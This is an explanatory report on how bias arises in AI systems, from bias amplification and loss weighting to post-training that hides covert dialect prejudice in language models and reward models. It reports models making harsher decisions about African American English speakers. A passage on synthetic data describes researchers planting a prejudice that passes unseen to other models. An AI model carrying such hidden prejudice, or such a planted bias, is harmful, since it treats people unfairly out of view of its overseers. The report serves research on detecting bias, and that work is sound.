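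The Gradient collected the argument that followed, much of which was about LeCun's manner towards Gebru, a Black woman and an expert on the subject. LeCun and Gebru disagreed less on the technical question than it first seemed. VentureBeat reported that LeCun explained in a 17-tweet thread that he had been talking about PULSE, not every system. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective and how people deploy the system. He still considered data the main source, because modern neural networks learn from raw pixels or text rather than from features that engineers pick by hand.

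The PULSE case partly supports his view. PULSE's developers also blamed the data, and according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent after they trained it on a more diverse collection.

The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi objected that even a system trained on the whole American population would produce different faces depending on how its designers penalised errors. Suppose a blurred picture fits the faces of 100 people, 75 with a skin brightness of 0.8 and 25 with a brightness of 0.4. If a model must give a single answer, minimising the average squared error gives the mean, 0.7, which is not the brightness of anyone in the group. Minimising the average absolute error gives the median, 0.8, so all 100 people come out light-skinned. This example supports El Mhamdi's point that the same data can give different results, but he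 expected the median to produce more Black faces, and here it makes the faces lighter.

*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) argues at more length against the belief that a model merely reflects its data. The choice of model and objective affects accuracy, and Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, saw no reason why it shouldn't also affect who bears the errors. She compared training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Fixing the data instead requires developers to know in advance which groups are at risk and to label those groups and every proxy for them, which is rarely feasible for images or text. She also thought that calling bias a data problem lets model designers leave it to somebody else.

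LeCun's preferred remedy was to show a network every category equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn, another researcher, pointed out that this is also an algorithmic choice. Both sides accepted that data and design matter, but disagreed about how much each contributes. To find out, researchers have to compare a model's output with its training data.

### Why a classifier exaggerates

Suppose a classifier has to label people in kitchen photographs as women or men. Some of the training photographs are too dark to tell, and two-thirds of the people in those are women. If the classifier answers "woman" at random two-thirds of the time, it will be right in (2/3)² + (1/3)² of the unclear cases, or about 56 percent. If it always answers "woman", it will be right in 67 percent of them. Training for accuracy therefore favors always answering "woman", which turns a 67 to 33 split in the data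 into 100 to 0 in the answers for unclear cases.

Training can add to the bias in the data, which is called bias amplification. If a random fraction *u* of the photographs are unclear, and the classifier labels all of those as women and the rest correctly, the share of women rises from *p* in the data to *p* + *u*(1 − *p*) in its answers. This can happen even when the photographs are well chosen and correctly labelled. Shah and colleagues count amplification as a separate origin of bias because a model can turn a small, even acceptable, difference between groups into a much larger one.

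Pretraining rewards language models for matching the proportions in their training text, but exaggeration can come afterwards, when a program turns the model's probabilities into words. Suppose the next word after "The nurse said that" is "she" with a probability of 0.75 and "he" with a probability of 0.25. A program that always takes the likeliest word will write "she" every time. Chat products usually draw words at random instead, but often after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "she" rises to 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.90, even though neither the training data nor the model has changed.

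### Measuring amplification

The founding measurement came from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained models on two collections of photographs, imSitu, from which they took 212 activities such as cooking, and COCO, from which they took 66 kinds of object. For an activity or object *o* and a gender *g*, they defined a bias score:

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g′*)

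Here *c* counts the images in which the two occur together, and the sum runs over both genders. Amplification is the average increase in the score from the training set to the model's predictions for new images, among pairs that already leaned towards one gender in the training set (a score above one half).

Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training images of cooking but in only 16 percent of the model's predictions. The formula above would give this result if the model couldn't tell the cook's gender in about half the photographs and always guessed "woman" for those. Men's share of the people serving food or drink fell from 40 to 12 percent. Average amplification was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects, rising to 0.072 and 0.081 for those with a score above 0.7. Amplification varied considerably, though, and only 46 percent of the activities showed any.

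Zhao and colleagues also wrote a program that adjusts a model's predictions to keep the gender ratio for each activity or object within 0.05 of the ratio in the training set. It cut amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in Zhao and colleagues' measure. Men make up about 71 percent of the people in COCO but appear in only 56 percent of the images with ovens, which is less often than chance would predict. The measure still treats ovens as associated with men, because 56 percent is more than half. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure therefore recorded a reduction in bias.

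The score also combines two kinds of error. Men's share of keyboard images rose from 70 percent in the data to 83 percent in the predictions. The model could have predicted keyboards that weren't there in images of men, or it could have labelled women at keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky checked the predictions against the true labels and found that it had labelled women as men. The model missed keyboards in men's photographs, while it labelled 78 percent of the people in keyboard images as men. An engineer who tried to fix the keyboard detector would have been working on the wrong part. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measure gives a separate figure for each kind of error.

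Wang and Russakovsky then made a much simpler correction than Zhao and colleagues had. The model predicted "man" for 75.6 percent of the images, but the true figure was 71.2 percent. They moved the cut-off for that prediction until the proportions matched. The average amplification in COCO, by the original measure, fell from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 under the earlier program. Most of the measured amplification therefore came from the default cut-off, which nobody had examined. An average near zero can still include errors in opposite directions that cancel out, as with the ovens.

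Researchers are still revising these measures. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, report that some measures based on co-occurrence don't work on balanced datasets and that others miss cases where a model weakens a bias. All these measures compare a model with its data, so a score of zero means only that the model is as biased as the data.

### When the prompts differ from the data

An unfair comparison can also make a model appear to amplify bias. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts and was trained on captioned images from the web. They requested pictures of people in 62 occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and measured how far the share of women was from 50 percent. On average, the share was 12.57 percentage points further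 from 50 percent in the generated pictures than in training images whose captions named the same occupation.

The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5 percent of the training captions did. Captions identified 68 percent of the female mechanics as women and only 30 percent of the male mechanics as men, much as people say "male nurse" more often than "female nurse". Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images overall, but only 10 percent in images whose captions didn't mention gender. Women also made up 10 percent of the engineers the model generated, so it had closely copied the gender ratio in the images whose captions resembled the prompt.

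Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions more like their prompts. The table gives the amplification that remained, in percentage points, for two of the four prompts and the average of all four.

| Training captions used for comparison | "Photo of the face of" | "Portrait photo of" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the job | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
| Captions without stated gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
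| Captions worded most like the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

About two-thirds of the average amplification disappeared, and when the researchers used the training captions as prompts, very little was left. Amplification for the portrait prompt fell by only half, so wording may not explain all of it.

Which explanation is right matters to developers, because a different training objective would be unlikely to help if the model already matches the relevant captions. It makes no difference to a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. The finding is also relevant to the studies of OLMo, which compared the model's stories with word counts from its corpus, because a neutral request for a story about a nurse may resemble only a small and unusual part of the text that mentions nurses.

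### Which models amplify most

Web data have too many hidden differences to settle whether training alone can add bias, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built an artificial test. They took standard collections of small images and divided the contents at random into two classes. They then turned some images into negatives to represent a social group. For example, negatives might make up 20 percent of the first class and 80 percent of the second. Being a negative had nothing to do with what an image showed, but a model could use it as a clue to the class.

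When negatives were equally common in both classes, there was no bias for the models to amplify. At intermediate levels of bias, they consistently exaggerated the link between class and negatives. Models with very little capacity amplified bias a lot, probably because they relied on the easiest clue. Amplification fell as capacity grew and then rose again, perhaps because the largest models could recognise both the object and the group, and used the group to become more confident.

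Models amplified bias heavily early in training when the group was easier to recognise than the class, but initially weakened it when the class was easier to recognise. This suggests that the risk is greatest where a person's group is obvious and the quality the system is meant to judge is hard to see, as in many hiring decisions.

Developers can reduce amplification by tuning a model, but they may lose some accuracy. Hall and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that helps keep a model's internal numbers small. The value that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the value that gave the best accuracy, so a team that tuned this setting for accuracy alone would have left in some avoidable bias. The experiments used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, and the exact pattern may not hold for large language models.

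### Average error and small groups

Besides amplifying bias in a model's outputs about groups, training can affect how often the model is wrong about them. The usual objective is to minimise the average error over all examples, so a group that makes up 5 percent of the data has 5 percent of the weight in that average.

Suppose 95 percent of the words in the training data come from a larger group of speakers and 5 percent from a smaller one. One version of a speech recogniser gets 5 percent of words wrong for the larger group and 20 percent for the smaller, so its average error is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20, or 5.75 percent. Another version gets 6 percent wrong for the larger group and 8 percent for the smaller, an average of 6.1 percent. Training that minimises average error selects the first version, although the second more than halves the smaller group's errors and raises the larger group's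 error rate by only one percentage point. A one-point improvement for the larger group offsets a 19-point loss for the smaller.

If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, the averages become 12.5 and 7 percent, and training selects the second version. This is in effect LeCun's remedy, and it works here because the data were good enough and only the weighting was wrong. It requires the developer to know which group each person belongs to. The conflict arises only when a model can't be accurate for both groups at once. A larger model, or one trained on more examples of the smaller group, might get both error rates down to 5 percent.

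The length of training has a similar effect. Hooker cites research showing that neural networks learn common patterns first and unusual or rare ones later. Developers often stop training when the average score on a test set no longer improves, which can happen before the model has learned much about rare cases.

### One model for groups that differ

More weight or more data won't fix aggregation bias, where the same input means different things in different groups. Besides the Chicago tweets, Suresh and Guttag give the example of women and men who have the same condition but may have different symptoms.

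A phrase might be abusive in 80 percent of the posts where outsiders use it but only 10 percent of the posts where members of a certain community use it. If outsiders wrote 90 percent of the training examples, a model that can't tell the two groups apart will give the phrase a 73 percent chance of being abusive (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10). That is close to the true rate for outsiders but far too high for the community. If the developer collects equal numbers of posts from each group, the estimate becomes 45 percent, which is wrong for both.

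The model needs information that distinguishes the two uses, such as the rest of the conversation or the dialect of the post. Suresh and Guttag suggest methods that let a model learn both what the groups have in common and how they differ. They warn that methods designed to make predictions independent of group membership probably won't solve the problem. A rule that a system must ignore group differences can therefore stop developers from correcting this kind of error.

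### Compression and private training

Companies shrink models to run them on phones or to make them cheaper and faster. They can prune a model by deleting the internal numbers, called weights, that seem to matter least, or quantise it by storing each weight less precisely. Accuracy falls surprisingly little on average. Hooker's lecture *ML beyond accuracy* gives the example of ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, which is 76.7 percent accurate when complete and 76.2 percent accurate with half its weights removed. Removing 90 percent of them lowers accuracy by only about 3 percent.

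To find out where that loss fell, Hooker and her colleagues trained sets of models with 0 to 99 percent of their weights removed, then compared the models' answers by class and by image. Most classes hardly changed, and the damage was concentrated in a few classes and in unusual images. An overall drop of three points could mean a three-point drop for everyone, or a 60-point drop for 5 percent of cases and none for the rest. In further work on labelled attributes such as gender and age, they found that compression disproportionately harmed the rarer groups.

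These results come from image classifiers, so they don't show how large the effect is in a compressed language model. The checking method is easier to apply to language models. A developer can run the full and compressed versions of a model on the same inputs and have people inspect only the cases where the answers differ. This doesn't require labels for race or gender, which addresses part of Hooker's complaint about data repairs.

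Private training harms small groups in a related way. It is meant to stop anyone from using a finished model to work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. At each step, the developer limits how much any one example can change the model (gradient clipping), then adds random noise. Hooker reports a 2019 study by Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which this reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces, and for people who tweeted in African American English, than for others.

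This side effect is hard to avoid because it follows from the privacy guarantee. If no individual can have much influence on a model, a group of 50 people can't have much either, while a group of 50,000 still can. Giving the smaller group more weight in training would increase each member's influence and so weaken their privacy. A hospital that wants both privacy and equal accuracy may have to recruit more patients from the smaller group.

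### Choosing models by benchmark

Developers keep the versions of a model that score best, so a flaw in the test affects which versions they choose. In the face-analysis benchmark, dark-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the images. An engineer who halved the error rate for those women from 40 to 20 percent would raise the overall score by 0.88 points. A colleague who improved the results for everyone else by one point would raise it by 0.96, so the team would keep the colleague's version. If teams repeat this choice over several years, their products may steadily improve overall but still work poorly for the same people.

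Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru exposed this problem in 2018 in *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial face-analysis products separately for women and men, for lighter and darker skin, and for each combination of the two. Suresh and Guttag recount that the products did drastically worse on dark-skinned women. Testing the combinations matters because separating results only by gender or only by skin tone can hide a high error rate for one combination. Suppose the four groups are equal in size, and a program makes errors on 40 percent of dark-skinned women and 4 percent of each other group. Its error rate would be 22 percent for women as a whole and 22 percent for dark-skinned people as a whole.

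The study changed what companies tested and sold. Suresh and Guttag report that developers began to use more balanced sets of faces as benchmarks, which gave them a reason to build models that work across groups. Prospect describes a new dataset that IBM built partly from Bollywood films, and says that face-analysis models trained on better data do better on darker faces, though it gives no error rates. VentureBeat says the research played a major part in the decisions by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to halt or end sales of face recognition to the police. But not every program that handles faces improved. PULSE, which appeared two years after the study, made some women look like men, as well as turning Obama white.

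Reporting a separate score for each group helps only if the benchmark has enough examples from each one. In a test set of 1,000 faces, a group that makes up 4.4 percent has only 44 people. If the program's true error rate for them is 20 percent, the measured rate could easily be from 8 to 32 percent, so a developer couldn't reliably tell a good version from a bad one. To give a reliable score, the small group has to make up a far larger share of the test set than of the population.

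## Does refining a trained model remove prejudice, hide it or add to it?

After pretraining, developers can show a language model how they want it to answer, which gives them a chance to correct prejudices it learned from its corpus. They have had considerable success in stopping models from stating stereotypes, but models may still act on stereotypes they no longer state. The people and programs that judge the models' answers also have biases.

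### The steps of post-training

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example answers, using the same next-word prediction as in pretraining. The model learns to imitate the content and style of the examples. If they are all in mainstream English, it learns that assistants write that way. Example stories and advice can also portray some groups more favourably than others.

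The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the best one. An annotator who finds African American English (AAE) rude may reject a good answer written in it, much as annotators marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive. Working conditions might also affect these choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, in which case collecting more comparisons would not cancel the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests of this hypothesis but have no results yet.

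Next, developers train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

P(*y*₁ ≻ *y*₂ | *x*) = exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [ exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂) ]

The probability P depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training lowers the average of −log P over the choices annotators made. The reward model then scores many answers that no annotator will see, including some in dialects that rarely appear in the comparisons.

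Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this step as

π_new(*y* | *x*) = π_old(*y* | *x*) · exp(*β r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of an answer before and after the adjustment, *β* sets how much the scores count, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

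This formula can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose annotators compare two equally good versions of an answer and choose the one in mainstream English 60 percent of the time. The reward model learns to score that version higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the language model originally wrote both versions equally often and *β* is 5, its odds of writing the mainstream one become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which means it writes that version 88 percent of the time.

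The formula can also leave a prejudice unchanged. If the reward model scores two answers equally because no annotator compared anything like them, the scores cancel, and the language model keeps the relative odds of the two answers that it learned in pretraining. Real training only approximates this, since making some answers more or less likely also affects others.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. This saves work, but the annotators' preferences still shape the result.

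Many developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as treating all groups with respect. Annotators or another language model can use these rules to compare answers. Written rules are easier to inspect than thousands of separate judgements, but words such as "respect" still have to be interpreted. If a model interprets them, its associations may affect the comparison. A rule against insulting racial groups may also fail to cover a request to rate a job applicant's writing that doesn't mention race.

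### Debiased word embeddings

Before chat assistants existed, researchers found that a repair could hide a bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed removing gender from the embeddings of neutral words such as "nurse". Their method deletes the part of each word's vector that lies along the direction from "she" to "he", so that "nurse" is no closer to one than to the other. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested this method and a later one, which trains new embeddings with most of the gender information in a single number that developers can then drop.

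They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the original leanings of 99.9 percent of the words before the first repair and 92.5 percent after it. After the second repair, they matched 85.6 percent. Random sorting would match about 50 percent. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words also predicted the leanings of 4,000 others, with 88.9 percent accuracy after the first repair and 96.5 percent after the second.

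The repairs failed because they changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but left most of its relations to other words unchanged. "Nurse" stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening résumés could still pick up gender from such words, as it could from "softball" before the repair. Developers had defined bias as a word's position along one direction and then set that position to zero, so their measure could not detect the bias that remained.

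### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for hidden prejudice in language models. In the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. The researchers adapted this technique to written text. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart in Standard American English began "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

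The researchers tested the models on 2,019 tweets in AAE and on standard English translations with the same meaning. Because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different subjects, the researchers repeated the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect. The results were consistent across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five that people associated most with African Americans in 1933 and 1951. These associations with the dialect, which Hofmann and colleagues call covert stereotypes, were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in the human studies.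 When prompts named African Americans, to test for overt stereotypes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

Dialect also affected the models' decisions. The models were less likely to match writers of AAE with jobs, especially jobs that require a degree, such as professor, psychologist and economist. The jobs they linked most with AAE included cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time for AAE and 62.1 percent for standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for AAE and 22.8 percent for standard English. These figures are evidence that dialect can change a model's decision about a person, but they don't predict wrongful convictions,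 because no real court decides cases this way.

The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, to check whether the models were marking down any text that departs from standard English. They found that such a general tendency could not adequately explain the results.

They compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what the feedback had changed. The table gives the average favourability of each model's strongest stereotypes, on a scale from −2 to 2.

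| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, about speakers of AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, the overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the change in the covert ones was small enough to be due to chance. The gap between them widened from about 1.4 points to 2.1, but only because the overt stereotypes improved. Human feedback therefore seems to have hidden the prejudice without making it worse. This is slightly uncertain, because the two models may have differed in other ways.

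Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers removed overt racism because they knew to look for it. Common preference datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Without such examples, the formula for post-training leaves pretrained associations unchanged.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs on 12 traits. The bias against AAE was much larger when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job candidates, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. The earlier finding that overt prejudice is milder came from prompts that named African Americans, not their dialect, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Post-training may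 have taught models to describe a racial group favourably without affecting how they rate its speech.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training a model to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but less consistently when it was given them side by side.

The other study, *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), examined a variety of Dutch that draws on the languages of several ethnic groups. All seven models linked its vocabulary with names that suggest a migration background, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 had some of the strongest links. Such a link may reflect who uses the words, so it is not in itself a prejudice. But it means a recent model can infer someone's background from their vocabulary,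 and any prejudice about that background could then affect its answer.

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

A model can also pass an explicit test and fail an indirect one on subjects other than dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 a standard test called BBQ. Some of its questions do not include enough information to answer, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb when both men ran from the scene. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on these questions 98 percent of the time.

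They then adapted the Implicit Association Test. The model receives a shuffled list of words from two categories, such as career and family, and has to match each word with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. The score is the share of career words matched with Ben plus the share of family words matched with Julia, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 scored 0.43 (5/7 + 5/7 − 1) by matching five of seven science subjects with boys and five of seven arts subjects with girls. In another, it scored the maximum of 1 by matching all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Across eight models, the researchers found biases on 19 of 21 topics, although the bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people.

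Word associations do no harm by themselves, so Bai and colleagues also tested the models' decisions. In one test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. In another, it tended to recommend a white candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. The biases in decisions were weaker than those in word lists. The models also refused to answer in about 20 percent of the decision tests but in none of the word tests, so post-training had taught them to be careful with some decisions.

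Both tests force a model to choose between two people or groups. They can show which one it favors, but not how often this preference would affect an ordinary conversation. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026), which used another adapted psychological test, found biased associations in some models but not in others.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training to find out whether post-training causes the gap between explicit and implicit tests. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. The table gives the percentage of answers biased against "black".

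| Prompt | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agree with a statement | 49.6 | 8.1 |
| Implicit: pair the words | 64.1 | 91.4 |

Random pairing would give 50 percent on the implicit prompts, so post-training moved the model further from an unbiased result. Unlike the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, this is evidence that refining can increase a hidden bias.

How serious that is depends on whether the model treated "black" as a colour or a race. When the researchers specified that the words were colours, the figure hardly changed, at 93.6 percent. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5 percent, so the post-trained model leaned slightly against the stereotype. The model may have been pairing revolvers with a colour rather than with people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it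 as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, but the original result is weak evidence about how the model would treat a named person.

They argue that post-training made the model less likely to interpret ambiguous words as racial, so it did not apply what it had learned about avoiding racism. To test this, they trained a smaller Llama 3 model on 431 prompts that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, each paired with an answer that took the words to refer to race. Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 42.4 percent, and explicit bias fell too, but some versions then failed to give a clear answer about 17 percent of the time. This fix worked by making the model more sensitive to race, whereas the embedding repairs had tried to delete information about gender.

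### Reward models that score African American English lower

Reward models can also introduce bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to convert all the texts into African American English (AAE) and checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher. All 17 did worse on the AAE versions, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

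In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but it scored an answer that gave a PIN higher when the text was in African American English (AAE). An assistant trained with such a reward model might be less safe for people who write in AAE. The researchers found little AAE in the datasets used to train reward models, which may partly explain the errors.

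The reward models also gave lower scores to AAE versions of the same answers. This may be partly because the conversion program's output was awkward, since reviewers had rated the naturalness of some of it at only 3.01 out of 5. When the 17 models scored text written by people, six gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine gave higher scores to the AAE ones, and two showed no clear difference. But that test used mostly tweets, without prompts, which is not what reward models normally score. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general tendency to score AAE lower.

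Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models scored mainstream English replies higher, even when the prompt was in AAE. Training an assistant with these models would push it towards mainstream English whatever the user writes. Some users may want that. The researchers cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They argue that AAE speakers should have a say in the choice, which the reward model currently determines by default.

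Good performance on standard benchmarks doesn't rule out such biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models. The leading ones preferred sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred sentences that match stereotypes about gender and professions. The two tendencies nearly cancelled out in the average, so a developer who saw only the overall score would think the models were neutral.

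### Whose opinions reward models favour

Preference data also contain opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of people. A group's alignment was 1 minus the distance between the two sets of percentages, with that distance measured as a share of the largest possible distance.

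The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same, including people from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. They matched some religious groups and people with strong political views less well. Instructing the models to adopt a particular group's perspective did not overcome their biases.

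These rankings are surprising because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which language datasets and models aligned best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The method may explain part of the difference. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally will produce nearly equal percentages, which will most closely match those of a group whose members disagree with one another. A group with strong shared views will then look poorly represented even if the model isn't biased against it.

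Critics of AI companies also say that post-training gives models a political slant, because annotators and the people who write the rules pass on their own views. This is plausible, and Christian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Suyash Fulay and colleagues that found political bias in reward models but did not establish its source. But a slant in a finished assistant could have come from the corpus instead. Elle's results also don't suggest a simple slant towards educated liberals.

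Any measure of slant also needs a standard of neutrality. A developer could aim to match the average voter, give each side equal space or decline to take a position. An assistant that meets one of these standards may fail another. The developer can't use a survey to settle which standard to choose, because that is a political decision.

### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, which developers then train on comparisons. Christian and colleagues tested how much of the original model's values remain after this training. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about communion,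 such as "love" and "friends". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference before any post-training.

They then trained their own reward models on both, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to largely remove it, and even that did not close the gap between either of these models and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, still showed a difference between Llama and Gemma, though that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

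The pretrained model can therefore influence the finished assistant twice, through its own probabilities and through the reward model that is supposed to correct them. The study did not test for prejudice, and preferring "freedom" to "love" is not a prejudice against any group. But if associations with social groups persist in the same way as that preference did, unprejudiced annotators might still produce a prejudiced reward model, particularly if they provide few comparisons that involve those groups.

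### Prejudice carried by generated text

Developers increasingly use text written by one model to train another, because it is cheap and easy to control. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested whether such text can carry a prejudice that no reader would notice. They deliberately planted a prejudice about a group in some models, had those models write stories and computer code, and removed anything that mentioned the group. Other models trained on the remaining text became more likely to give stereotyped answers about that group, though their general abilities were largely unaffected. Stories usually had a larger effect than code.

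The researchers planted the prejudice and reported each model's most biased result during training, so the study doesn't establish how much prejudice ordinary generated text carries. It does show a weakness in checking example answers one at a time, since individually harmless examples can be harmful as a collection. A statistical screening method detected some of the contamination.

### What refining does reduce

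The reductions in overt stereotyping are valuable because an assistant that calls African Americans lazy does representational harm each time, whatever it infers from a user's dialect. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the pretrained models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but those from only some of the post-trained models did.

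Some newer models also do better on indirect tests. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without letting the models reason step by step before answering. The table gives the average scores, where 0 means no bias.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
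|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the bias by more than two-thirds in the OpenAI and Claude models but made no significant difference in the others. The OpenAI figures compare two separate models, so reasoning may not account for all of the reduction in OpenAI's case.

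Apsel and Jones then tested words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", which tends to appear near unpleasant words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. It may instead give a model time to recognise a stereotype and apply what it learned about stereotypes in post-training. If so, the association remains, and a company that turns off reasoning to save money could bring the bias back.

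Developers can find out how refining affected a model's prejudice only by testing the model in the form people will use. Hofmann and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers commonly tested for overt racism but not for covert racism, and a good score on a test for overt racism is weak evidence that a model treats speakers of different dialects equally. A company that sells a model for ranking job applicants could show it pairs of applications side by side, differing only in dialect or name, and compare its choices.

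## How does bias arise once people use the system?

Some biases appear only when people use a model, so developers can miss them when they test it before release. People may use the model for a purpose it doesn't suit, trust it too much, follow its output for some groups but not others, or change how it behaves. The model's output may also become its next training data.

### Risk scores in sentencing

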